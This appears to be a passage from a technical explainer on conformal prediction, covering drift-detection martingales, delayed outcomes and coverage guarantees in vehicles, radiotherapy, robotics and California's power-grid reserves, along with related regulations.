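Alarms came earlier and more often as the drift increased, but the monitor raised no alarm in 11 of 20 runs even at the strongest drift. One reason is that a random direction often captures little of the error. Valentin notes that testing along the worst direction would be faster but requires knowing that direction in advance. The monitor also needs the robot's true position, which is available in a simulation or a laboratory but often not after deployment.

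### Looking for any change in the scores

A conformal test martingale tests for any departure from exchangeability instead of counting misses. It ranks each new score among all the scores so far and converts the rank into a percentile p between 0 and 1. If the scores are exchangeable and ties are broken at random, these percentiles are independent and uniform. The evidence against exchangeability is the product of f(p) over all the scores so far, where f is a non-negative function that averages 1 between 0 and 1. For example, f(p) = 0.5/√(1 − p) multiplies the evidence by 5 when a score is at the 99th percentile and by about 0.7 when it is at the median, so a run of unusually large scores increases the evidence. Ville's inequality again limits false alarms.

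This test can detect changes that do not affect coverage. Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that operators should ignore such harmless shifts because unnecessary alarms waste resources. They also note that the result depends heavily on the choice of score.

Another problem is that scores from after the change enter the comparison set, so new scores soon look normal. Suppose that scores follow an exponential distribution and their mean doubles. The median new score is at the 75th percentile of the old scores. Once half of the comparison set comes from after the change, the same score is only at about the 63rd percentile, and once nine tenths does, it is at about the 53rd.

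### Changes that come late

Evidence also tends to shrink while the miss rate is at its 10 percent target. In the coverage monitor with multipliers of 2 and 8/9, the natural logarithm of the evidence then falls by an average of 0.037 per outcome. After 1,000 outcomes at that rate, the monitor would need about 930 more outcomes at a 20 percent miss rate to reach its threshold of 100.

*Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) shows that the detection delay of standard conformal test martingales can grow in proportion to the time before the change. The paper's remedy is to start a new product of evidence at every step. If the products' starting values sum to at most 1, their total still satisfies Ville's inequality, and the delay grows only with the logarithm of the time before the change. Starting every product at 1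 allows faster detection, but the method then controls only the average time to a false alarm, and a false alarm will eventually occur.

The table applies these ideas to the coverage monitor when the miss rate doubles after 1,000 normal outcomes. The weighted version uses starting amounts that decline very slowly. The last version resets the evidence to 1 whenever it falls below 1.

| Monitor | Threshold | False-alarm guarantee | Outcomes needed to detect the change |
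|---|---|---|---|
| Single product | 100 | at most a 1% chance ever | about 930 |
| Weighted restarts | 100 | at most a 1% chance ever | about 355 |
| Reset to 1 | 10,000 | at least 10,000 outcomes on average before a false alarm | about 207 |

A system that shuts down a factory at every alarm may need a stricter guarantee against false alarms. If an alarm only prompts an engineer to look at the data, an occasional false one is usually acceptable.

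### Keeping the reference set fixed

Comparing new scores only with the original calibration scores prevents contamination, but the percentiles are then no longer independent, because they all share the same calibration set. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, published in September, calculate this dependence exactly. The n calibration scores create n + 1 gaps, and the t-th new score falls into a given gap with probability

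(1 + number of earlier new scores in that gap) / (n + t)

With 19 calibration scores, the first new score has a 1/20 chance of exceeding them all. If it does, the next new score has a 2/21 chance of exceeding the same 19, by the same counting that gives Marques's formula for the next hit. A few large scores in a row are therefore weaker evidence of a change in the data than they would be if the percentiles were independent, because the calibration scores may have been unusually low by chance. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most a, averaged over calibration sets.

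Kuang and Xia tested the method on corrupted photographs by monitoring an image classifier's uncertainty about each one. The table shows how many photographs each method needed to detect 80 percent of the changes, with a false-alarm limit of 5 percent. The earlier fixed-reference method by Shaer and colleagues widens its allowance for error when the reference set is small.

| Clean reference images | Growing reference | Earlier fixed reference | Kuang and Xia |
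|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 176 | more than 5,000 | 28 |
| 30 | 61 | 3,757 | 23 |
| 50 | 40 | 94 | 20 |

These results are for a version that tests for scores shifting up or down. It almost never detected a symmetric change in spread within 1,000 observations, whereas a version that compares the centre with the tails almost always did. Running both and averaging their evidence can detect either kind of change, with a small delay.

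A small calibration set also limits what any method can detect. If there are 20 calibration cases and Gaussian scores shift by half a standard deviation, any distribution-free monitor with a 5 percent false-alarm limit has at most a 72 percent chance of ever detecting the change. Collecting more new data doesn't remove this limit, because the 20 cases are the only information about the original distribution.

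The method of Shaer and colleagues subtracts a penalty for errors in the reference distribution, so evidence of a shift tends to grow only if the average percentile differs from 50 by more than an allowance. The allowance is 4.3 points for 1,000 reference cases and 13.6 points for 100, with a 5 percent chance that it is too small. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, October 2026) adds weighted restarts, which improve the method for late changes and remove the need to tune it.

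In the main photograph test, with 1,000 reference images and a change after 8,000 clean ones, the new method took a median of 51 photographs to detect the change, against 245 for the older one. It was slower than the older methods only when the change came after 125 clean images. Observed false-alarm rates were below 5 percent for every method except the one with a growing reference set, which reached 10 percent in tests with 4,000 reference images. The theoretical guarantee is weaker than these results, because a 5 percent false-alarm limit for a good reference set and a 5 percent chance of a bad one give an overall bound of 9.75 percent.

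### Missing or late outcomes

The photograph tests needed no labels because they monitored the classifier's uncertainty rather than its errors. They therefore measure how quickly monitoring detects a change in the inputs, not whether coverage has fallen. In the earlier examples, coverage could stay at 90 percent when the mix of sites changed, and it fell on a deteriorating grid although the inputs looked the same. An input alarm is a reason to check outcomes, but outcomes still need checking when there is no alarm.

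*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) describes a classifier for mental-health data whose performance declined during a simulation. Tests on the most important inputs detected no shift, and a separate check of all 22 inputs gave occasional alerts that were unrelated to the size of the change. A detector based on true outcomes raised an alarm soon after the decline began if the outcomes arrived immediately, but with realistic delays of months to years it never raised one during the simulation.

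Some methods estimate performance from the model's predicted probabilities. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) warns that these estimates become biased, typically overstating performance, when the relation between inputs and outcomes changes. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) uses a second model to predict the first model's errors and calibrates the alarm threshold to allow for mistakes in those predictions. The method worked for several kinds of shift on real data, but a model trained on past errors may miss some new ones.

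Late outcomes delay an alarm but do not invalidate it. In the earlier example, with 10 predictions a day and outcomes 30 days late, the monitor for a 20 percent miss rate would take about 40 days to reach its threshold. By then, the model would have made about 400 predictions with reduced coverage.

Outcomes that never arrive are harder to handle, especially if the model influences which ones people collect. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) distinguishes random audits from audits whose probability depends on the model's prediction. For example, a hospital might follow up only patients with a high predicted risk, whose miss rate may differ from that of other patients. If every patient has a known, non-zero chance of follow-up, weighting each result by the inverse of that chance corrects the average. A random audit is simpler, but one that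 checks 5 percent of cases needs about 2,080 predictions to collect 104 outcomes.

A monitor can estimate the miss rate by combining a few audited outcomes with many predicted ones. Suppose a second model predicts that 14 percent of recent intervals missed, but in a random audit the actual miss rate is 3 percentage points higher than it predicted. The corrected estimate is 17 percent. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses this idea in a monitor with a false-alarm guarantee that doesn't require the second model to be accurate. *Extending Prediction-Powered Inference through Conformal Prediction* (2025) builds e-values from similar data. On a dataset of forest types, these e-values detected excessive risk much faster than e-values built from the labelled cases alone.

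### Overlapping forecasts and adapting models

Conformal test martingales require exchangeable scores, but ordinary forecasting can produce scores that are not exchangeable. *The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li et al., 2026) studies models that forecast the next 96 time steps at every step. Two successive forecasts share 95 of their 96 outcomes, so their errors are closely related even if the model is perfect.

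In a simulation with no change in the data, a monitor with a 5 percent false-alarm limit raised an alarm in 2 or 3 of 60 runs when each forecast had fresh noise, but in 58 or 59 when outcomes overlapped. Using only forecasts 96 steps apart restored the false-alarm guarantee when the scoring rule was fixed. On real data, this spacing greatly reduced the alarms but did not restore the guarantee, because other kinds of dependence remained.

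Misses from overlapping forecasts also cluster, so the same problem affects coverage monitors. Suppose a utility predicts every day the total length of power cuts over the next seven days. Checking only every seventh forecast avoids the overlap, but collecting 104 outcomes then takes about two years.

Adaptation can cause the opposite problem, hiding a real change. Han and colleagues monitored the errors of a model that used its recent errors to correct its forecasts. After a lasting change, the corrections removed the signal from those errors within 96 steps. A detector found the change within 960 steps in 28 of 45 test runs when it used the unadapted model's errors, but in none when it used the adapted model's errors. The adaptive interval updates described earlier can also hide a change, by widening the intervals until the miss rate returns to its target. An operator can avoid this by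 also recording what the intervals would have been without these updates and monitoring their misses.

### Responding to an alarm

*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026), which describes software for these monitors, leaves the response to the user, since an alarm shows only that the data have probably changed. The quickest response is to widen the intervals, which, as Valentin notes, makes planning software act more cautiously, but it is hard to know by how much. If the average power cut doubles from 1 to 2 hours, raising the upper bound from 3.0 to 4.5 hours still leaves 10.5 percent of cuts above it, and reaching the intended 5 percent requires a bound of 6.0 hours. Raising the bound also doesn't make batteries already installed last longer.

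Recalibration estimates the correction from recent outcomes. These should be collected after the change, and preferably after the alarm, because the outcomes that triggered the alarm contain an unusually high share of misses. A small calibration set gives an unreliable correction. If only the mix of inputs has changed, reweighting the old calibration set is faster. Retraining is necessary when the fitted quantiles no longer follow the outcomes, and it requires new calibration and test cases as well as new training data.

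Until then, the system can fall back on a simpler rule, hand decisions to a person, or give no prediction. *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (2026) builds this last option into the intervals. In simulations with two shifts, the method kept the average miss rate below its target throughout every run, while the miss rate of ordinary conformal intervals exceeded the target in every run. But the method gave wider intervals, sometimes abstained, and took a few hundred periods to begin giving bounded intervals.

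Automatic responses to alarms also need testing. In the experiments by Han and colleagues, an alarm caused the adapting model to reset part of its memory. A three-step disturbance in the weather data then led to runaway errors with two of the three forecasting models. When outcomes arrived immediately, 60 of 450 runs failed this way with the full response, and only one failed without the reset. When outcomes were delayed, failures were rare with or without the reset.

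The monitor has to restart after every repair, and each restart adds another chance of a false alarm. An operator who wants to keep the total probability of a false alarm below 1 percent can allow 0.5 percent for the first monitor, 0.25 percent for the second, and half the previous allowance for each one after that. The alarm thresholds are the reciprocals of these allowances (200, 400, 800 and so on), so the monitor takes slightly longer to detect a problem after each repair.

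## Quantile intervals in vehicles, medicine and other safety-critical uses

A system that acts on a prediction interval usually compares the unfavourable end with a safety limit. For example, a car should delay braking only if the upper bound on its stopping distance is shorter than the free road ahead. The system proceeds if the bound is within the limit. Otherwise, it can slow down and compute a new bound, ask a person to decide, or use a fallback such as stopping.

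Let U be the upper bound and L the limit. The system proceeds only if U ≤ L, so any outcome above L is then also above U. This gives

P(system proceeds and outcome exceeds L) ≤ P(outcome exceeds U) ≤ α

The inequality holds only if the calibration data show what happens when the system takes the action. It also averages over all cases, including those where the system did not proceed.

### A road vehicle with damaged steering

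Reuter, Schubert and colleagues (2026), in *Equalized Coverage in Motion Control Performance Prediction for Self-Adaptive Road Vehicles*, applied this rule to a simulated research car with four wheels that steer, brake and drive independently. When a steering motor weakens or fails, the car may stray further from its planned path. They used the road's shape, the car's speed and each wheel's remaining capacity to predict, with CQR, the largest sideways deviation during a manoeuvre. They chose CQR partly because it runs quickly. Reachability analysis, which computes every state a vehicle could get into, is often too slow to run while driving if the model has more than five state variables, and this car's model has 10.

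The experiment combined 222 road segments from the inner ring road of Braunschweig, Germany, with 15 manoeuvres and 10 fault settings, which gave 33,300 simulated runs. Of these, 4,000 were set aside for calibration and another 4,000 for testing. The table shows coverage at a nominal level of 90 percent. The sharper curves have a radius of less than about 333 metres.

| Calibration | All test runs | Gentle curves | Sharper curves |
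|---|---|---|---|
| One correction | 90.8% | 94.3% | 84.8% |
| Separate corrections by curvature | 90.6% | 90.5% | 90.8% |

The overall figures are weak evidence because Reuter and colleagues considered only networks whose coverage on these same test runs was between 89 and 91 percent. The runs also share 222 road segments, so the test provides little evidence about new roads unless the test segments were kept out of training and calibration.

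In their example, the car approaches a parked vehicle at 50 km/h and has about 0.75 metres of clearance on each side of its lane. The planner considers five lane changes, from gentle to abrupt. With healthy steering, the upper bounds were 0.04 to 0.05 metres above the deviations that occurred. With severe damage, the margin grew to about 0.2 metres:

| Maximum sideways acceleration (m/s²) | Actual deviation | Upper bound | Decision |
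|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.26 m | 0.45 m | acceptable |
| 3.0 | 0.29 m | 0.49 m | acceptable |
| 3.5 | 0.32 m | 0.49 m | acceptable |
| 4.0 | 0.35 m | 0.56 m | acceptable |
| 4.5 | 0.68 m | 0.87 m | reject |

If the planner had to reject all five, the car would stop in its lane.

The spread of the deviations depended most strongly on whether at least two of the wheels' steering or drive capacities had fallen to a tenth of normal or less. Reuter and colleagues instead grouped the runs by curvature, which gave the best results, and they report coverage only for those groups. Coverage could therefore be lower for badly damaged cars, which most need the prediction. They also stress that simulation cannot establish how reliable the predictor would be on real roads, and that moving obstacles, such as pedestrians, would require further assumptions.

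### A robot that reports when its goal is in doubt

In *Will My Robot Achieve My Goals?*, Guyer and Dietterich (2022) reverse the usual problem of finding an interval for a chosen probability. The user chooses an acceptable range for the final result, and the system estimates the probability that the result will be within it. If that probability drops below a threshold such as 0.99, the system alerts the user while there is still time to help.

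CQR cannot supply this probability, because its corrections can produce the same interval at two different levels. Suppose a fitted 80 percent interval from 1.0 to 9.0 is too narrow, while the 90 percent interval from 0.5 to 9.5 is too wide. If CQR widens the first by 0.2 at each end and narrows the second by 0.3 at each end, both become 0.8 to 9.2, and that one interval would have a probability of both 80 and 90 percent.

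Guyer and Dietterich avoid this by correcting percentiles instead of outcomes. Suppose the fitted model places the ends of the user's range at the 10th and 90th percentiles, which implies an 80 percent chance of success. If 14 of 99 calibration outcomes were below their own predicted 10th percentile and 83 were below their 90th, the corrected estimate is (83 − 14)/100, or 69 percent. The method adds a margin of 1/(n + 1) on each side, where n is the number of calibration outcomes. Here the margin is 1 percentage point.

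They tested it with quantile forests on two simulated tasks, fighting a battle in the computer game StarCraft 2 and controlling an invasive tree along a river. Each task had 10,000 episodes, with a quarter used for training and a quarter for calibration. The 80 percent intervals covered 80.3 percent of outcomes in the game and 79.9 percent on the river, though the paper does not report their widths. Predicted probabilities of success differed from observed frequencies by an average of 1.3 percentage points in the game and 0.4 on the river.

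An average error of 1.3 percentage points is small for most purposes, but it is larger than the entire 1% failure rate that a threshold of 0.99 allows. The guarantee also applies to each time step separately, while a system that can raise an alert at any moment relies on all the steps together.

### Radiotherapy doses for whole patients

Radiotherapy planners need to know what dose a tumour and the organs around it can receive. Neural networks trained on past treatment plans can predict this dose for every voxel, a small cube of the patient's scan. In *A First Application of Split Conformal Prediction for Dose Prediction*, Brodeur, Charest and Archambault (2026) put conformal intervals around the average prediction of 16 networks. Unlike the two previous studies, theirs does not use quantile regression.

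Voxels from the same patient are closely related, so Brodeur and colleagues give each patient a single score, as Bahmani did for each tissue test. One version uses the patient's largest voxel error, which guarantees the intervals contain the dose in every voxel for at least 90 percent of patients. The other uses the 90th percentile of the patient's voxel errors, which guarantees the intervals contain the dose in at least 90 percent of voxels for at least 90 percent of patients.

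They trained and tuned the networks on 240 patients with head and neck cancer, then repeatedly split another 100 patients into 50 for calibration and 50 for testing. The table gives typical interval widths in gray (Gy), the unit of absorbed dose. In every row, between 89 and 91 percent of patients met the stated condition.

| Voxels to cover | Calibration | Organs at risk | Tumour target | Rest of body |
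|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Whole body | 56.1 | 45.5 | 43.9 |
| All | By region | 36.5 | 24.8 | 43.9 |
| At least 90% | Whole body | 17.9 | 17.9 | 17.7 |
| At least 90% | By region | 15.4 | 8.6 | 19.2 |
| At least 90% | By region, scaled by ensemble disagreement | 14.6 | 8.1 | 12.6 |

The highest target dose was 70 Gy, so an interval 56 Gy wide can hardly show whether an organ will stay within its tolerance. The narrower intervals can be wrong for a tenth of the voxels, and these could all lie in one sensitive place. Calibrating by region reduces this risk, but the study treated all organs at risk as a single region.

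The guarantee for every voxel also implies at least 90 percent coverage for any fixed voxel. The weaker version guarantees only that average voxel coverage is at least 81 percent (0.9 × 0.9), although average coverage in the tests was above 93 percent in every region.

Part of the intervals' width comes from differences in planners' choices. A doctor may sacrifice one of a patient's salivary glands to spare the other, and either choice can be acceptable. The interval for each gland must therefore include both high and low doses, so together the intervals allow a plan that damages both glands. Brodeur and colleagues suggest predicting clinically important properties of the whole plan. Their study was offline, and no clinic used the intervals to plan treatment.

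### A power grid in routine operation

California's grid operator, CAISO, has used quantile regression in its real-time market since February 2023. The market reserves generating capacity in case net load, which is demand minus wind and solar power, differs from the forecast. Under the earlier histogram method, CAISO set the amount from the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of past errors at the same hour. Quantile regression makes these percentiles depend on current forecasts. The method fits separate quantile regressions for errors in demand, wind and solar forecasts, then combines their predictions into one variable for a final quantile regression on net load.

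CAISO's *Review of mosaic quantile regression for estimating net load uncertainty* (2023), by the operator's market monitoring department, compared the two methods from February to September 2023. These are the results for the 15-minute market:

| Method | Upward coverage | Upward reserve | Downward coverage | Downward reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile regression | 96% | 1,367 MW | 96% | 1,243 MW |
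| Histogram | 97% | 1,510 MW | 97% | 1,363 MW |

Quantile regression required about 9 percent less capacity but missed slightly more often. The monitors compared coverage with a 95 percent target for the whole range, but the figures appear to be for each direction separately, which would make the right target 97.5 percent. Misses of 4 percent in each direction would leave about 92 percent of outcomes within the range.

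The regressions had little data for such extreme levels. A weekday model used about 514 observations, of which only about 13 lay beyond the fitted quantile, and a weekend model had only about five beyond it. Only 35 percent of the coefficients the monitors tested differed significantly from zero. Without caps, the predicted requirements ranged from −870,000 to 400,000 MW. The monitors advised CAISO to consider returning to the histogram while it developed something better.

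CAISO kept the regression and its caps, which applied in about 9 percent of intervals in early 2026, according to CAISO's *2026 Q1 WEIM Resource Sufficiency Evaluation Report* (2026). It also uses the regression to test whether each area of a wider western market has enough capacity of its own. An area that fails may face a limit on imports, unless it has joined a scheme that lifts the limit for a surcharge. The PacifiCorp West utility area failed the test in 43 quarter-hours while in the scheme and incurred about $492,000 in charges.

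The regression learns from errors in forecasts made 45 to 55 minutes ahead, but the test uses forecasts made up to 102.5 minutes ahead. Coverage therefore falls towards the end of each hour. The monitors had recommended separate models for different uses in 2023.

CAISO now also buys reserves a day ahead. ESIG (2024), an energy research group, describes how quantile regression sets the requirements for these reserves at the same two percentiles for every hour. CAISO's *Extended Day Ahead Market EDAM Performance* (2026) gives some evidence that the reserves changed how operators run the grid. Operators manually adjusted for uncertainty 19 percent of the time in July 2026, down from 61 percent in July 2025. The new reserves contributed to the fall, but the figures do not separate their effect from other changes between the two summers.

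### Coverage among the cases a system acts on

If 10 percent of intervals miss the true value and a system acts on 20 percent of cases, all the misses could fall among the cases it acts on. Half of its actions would then rest on a wrong interval. The miss rate within any group of cases is at most the overall miss rate, α, divided by the group's share of all cases.

Outcomes are likely to fall outside their bounds more often in cases that look safe, because the model may have underestimated the danger in some of them. Suppose a company wants to install 2.5-hour batteries wherever the 95 percent upper bound on the length of a power cut is below 2.5 hours. In the earlier example of estimation errors, the model predicted 2 hours at half of the sites and 4 hours at the rest, although the true 0.95-quantile was 3.00 hours everywhere. Conformal calibration raises these bounds to 2.43 and 4.43 hours,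 so that 5 percent of all cuts exceed their bound. The company then chooses the first half of the sites, where 8.2 percent of cuts outlast the battery, although no site meets its requirement when judged by the true quantile.

The simplest remedy is to raise the coverage level, but this widens the intervals, so the system acts on fewer cases. If a system with 98 percent intervals acts on 20 percent of cases, the true value can fall outside the interval in up to a tenth of them. If it acts on only 10 percent, that limit rises to a fifth.

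Another remedy is to calibrate only on cases the system would act on. The selection rule may use the inputs and the trained model, but not the corrected bound, which depends on calibration outcomes. If the battery company calibrated only on sites with a fitted bound below 2.5 hours, the bound would rise to about 3.00 hours, and the company would know not to install the batteries.

Ying Jin and Emmanuel Candès developed a method for choosing from a batch of new cases. It gives each new case a p-value:

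p = (1 + number of unsafe calibration cases that looked at least as safe) / (n + 1)

To keep the expected share of unsafe cases among those selected below 5 percent, the method sorts the p-values of the m new cases and finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most 0.05 × k/m. It then selects the k cases with the smallest p-values. With 999 calibration cases and 100 new ones, it can select 20 if the 20th smallest p-value is at most 0.01, which means that no more than nine unsafe calibration cases looked as safe as the 20th new case. Because the method needs all the new cases together, it suits a hospital choosing which scans can skip a second review better than a car, which has to decide about each manoeuvre as it arises.

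### Feedback and repeated decisions

Acting on a bound can also change which cases the system encounters. Tabbara and colleagues switch from an ordinary controller to a safer one when the corrected lower bound on future safety is zero or less. They collect the calibration data with a system that switches based on the uncorrected estimate. The corrected bound triggers the switch earlier, which leads the system into different states, so the calibration and deployment data may no longer be exchangeable.

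They therefore add a second calibration, which uses complete runs of the final system and records the smallest safety margin reached in each run. After 99 runs, there is a 99 percent probability that the next run's margin will never fall below the lowest one recorded, provided the starting conditions of all the runs come from the same distribution.

Calibrating on whole runs also deals with the accumulation of misses. A bound with a 1 percent miss rate has a 63 percent chance of missing at least once in 100 independent decisions. For n decisions, independent or not, the chance is at most n times the miss rate. Using this limit to keep the chance of a miss to 1 percent over a trip with 1,000 decisions would therefore require a 99.999 percent bound for each decision, and at least 99,999 calibration cases. A bound based on the worst error of each trip needs only 99 trips for the same guarantee,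 but it can be very wide, as in the radiotherapy study. Misses also accumulate across trips, so with a 1 percent miss rate per trip, the chance of at least one miss in 100 independent trips is again 63 percent.

### How bad a miss can be

A quantile does not show how far outcomes go beyond it. In the battery example, the 0.95-quantile is 3.00 hours, and the cuts that exceed it last 4.00 hours on average. If a fifth of those long cuts lasted 24 hours instead, the quantile would stay at 3.00 hours, but their average length would double to 8.00 hours.

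This average is called the expected shortfall. For a continuous outcome, the expected shortfall at level τ is

ES_τ = E[Y | Y ≥ q_τ] = E[Y] + (smallest expected pinball loss at τ) / (1 − τ)

For the exponential power cuts, the smallest expected pinball loss at 0.95 is 0.15, so the formula gives 1 + 0.15/0.05 = 4.00 hours. The expected shortfall is harder to estimate than the quantile because it depends on every outcome in the tail. If outcomes have no maximum, no distribution-free method can give a useful upper limit on the expected shortfall, because a disaster too rare to appear in the data could raise the average to any value.

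Conformal risk control handles severity by limiting the average of a chosen loss, which must have a maximum B. Brodeur and colleagues describe its guarantee as an average over calibration sets and new cases, like that of ordinary conformal prediction. The method uses a setting λ, such as battery size, for which a larger value never increases the loss. It chooses the smallest λ that satisfies

(total loss on the n calibration cases + B) / (n + 1) ≤ target

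B stands in for the unknown loss of the new case. If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, this is ordinary split conformal prediction.

Suppose the loss is the number of hours without power, capped at 10, and the target is an average of 0.2 hours per power cut. With 99 calibration cuts, the chosen battery may leave the equipment without power for at most 10 hours in total across them, since (10 + 10)/100 = 0.2. Meeting this target requires at least 49 calibration cuts. Because of the cap, a three-day power cut counts the same as one that leaves the equipment without power for 10 hours, so a designer has to set the cap high enough to reflect the worst damage that matters.

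An average also does not show how losses are distributed. A limit of 10 percent on the expected share of missed voxels would allow 10 percent of voxels to be missed in every patient, or all voxels to be missed in one patient in ten. The patient-level guarantee of Brodeur and colleagues allows either case, but it limits how many patients can fall below 90 percent voxel coverage.

### What the rules require

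The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their life. In the instructions for use, providers must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. The Act does not require prediction intervals or set a coverage level. Aircraft and road vehicles largely come under their own approval laws.

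In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks developers for quantifiable generalisation bounds, which limit how much worse a model may perform on new data than on its training data. The paper is guidance, and it leaves the required performance to each application's safety assessment instead of setting one coverage level for prediction intervals.

US rules are much more specific for integrated continuous glucose monitors, which are sensors that can supply readings to automatic insulin pumps. For readings below 70 mg/dL, the manufacturer must measure the share that fall within 15 mg/dL of actual blood glucose, and the lower 95 percent confidence bound for that share must exceed 85 percent. For readings from 70 to 180 mg/dL, the tolerance is 15 percent and the bound must exceed 70 percent. No reading below 70 may correspond to an actual value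 above 180, and no reading above 180 may correspond to an actual value below 70. These are in effect coverage requirements for intervals of fixed width, with separate limits for different ranges, but they apply to measurements of current glucose and not to forecasts.

The grid rules leave the choice of percentile to a more detailed document. CAISO's *Flexible Ramping Product* (2026), the section of its tariff in force since 1 May, calls for an uncertainty requirement for every run of the real-time market but does not specify a percentile. It refers to a separate manual for the tools that estimate forecast errors. It also limits the total cost of the reserves to the expected cost of the imbalances that would occur without them, so CAISO may buy less than the full requirement when reserves are expensive.
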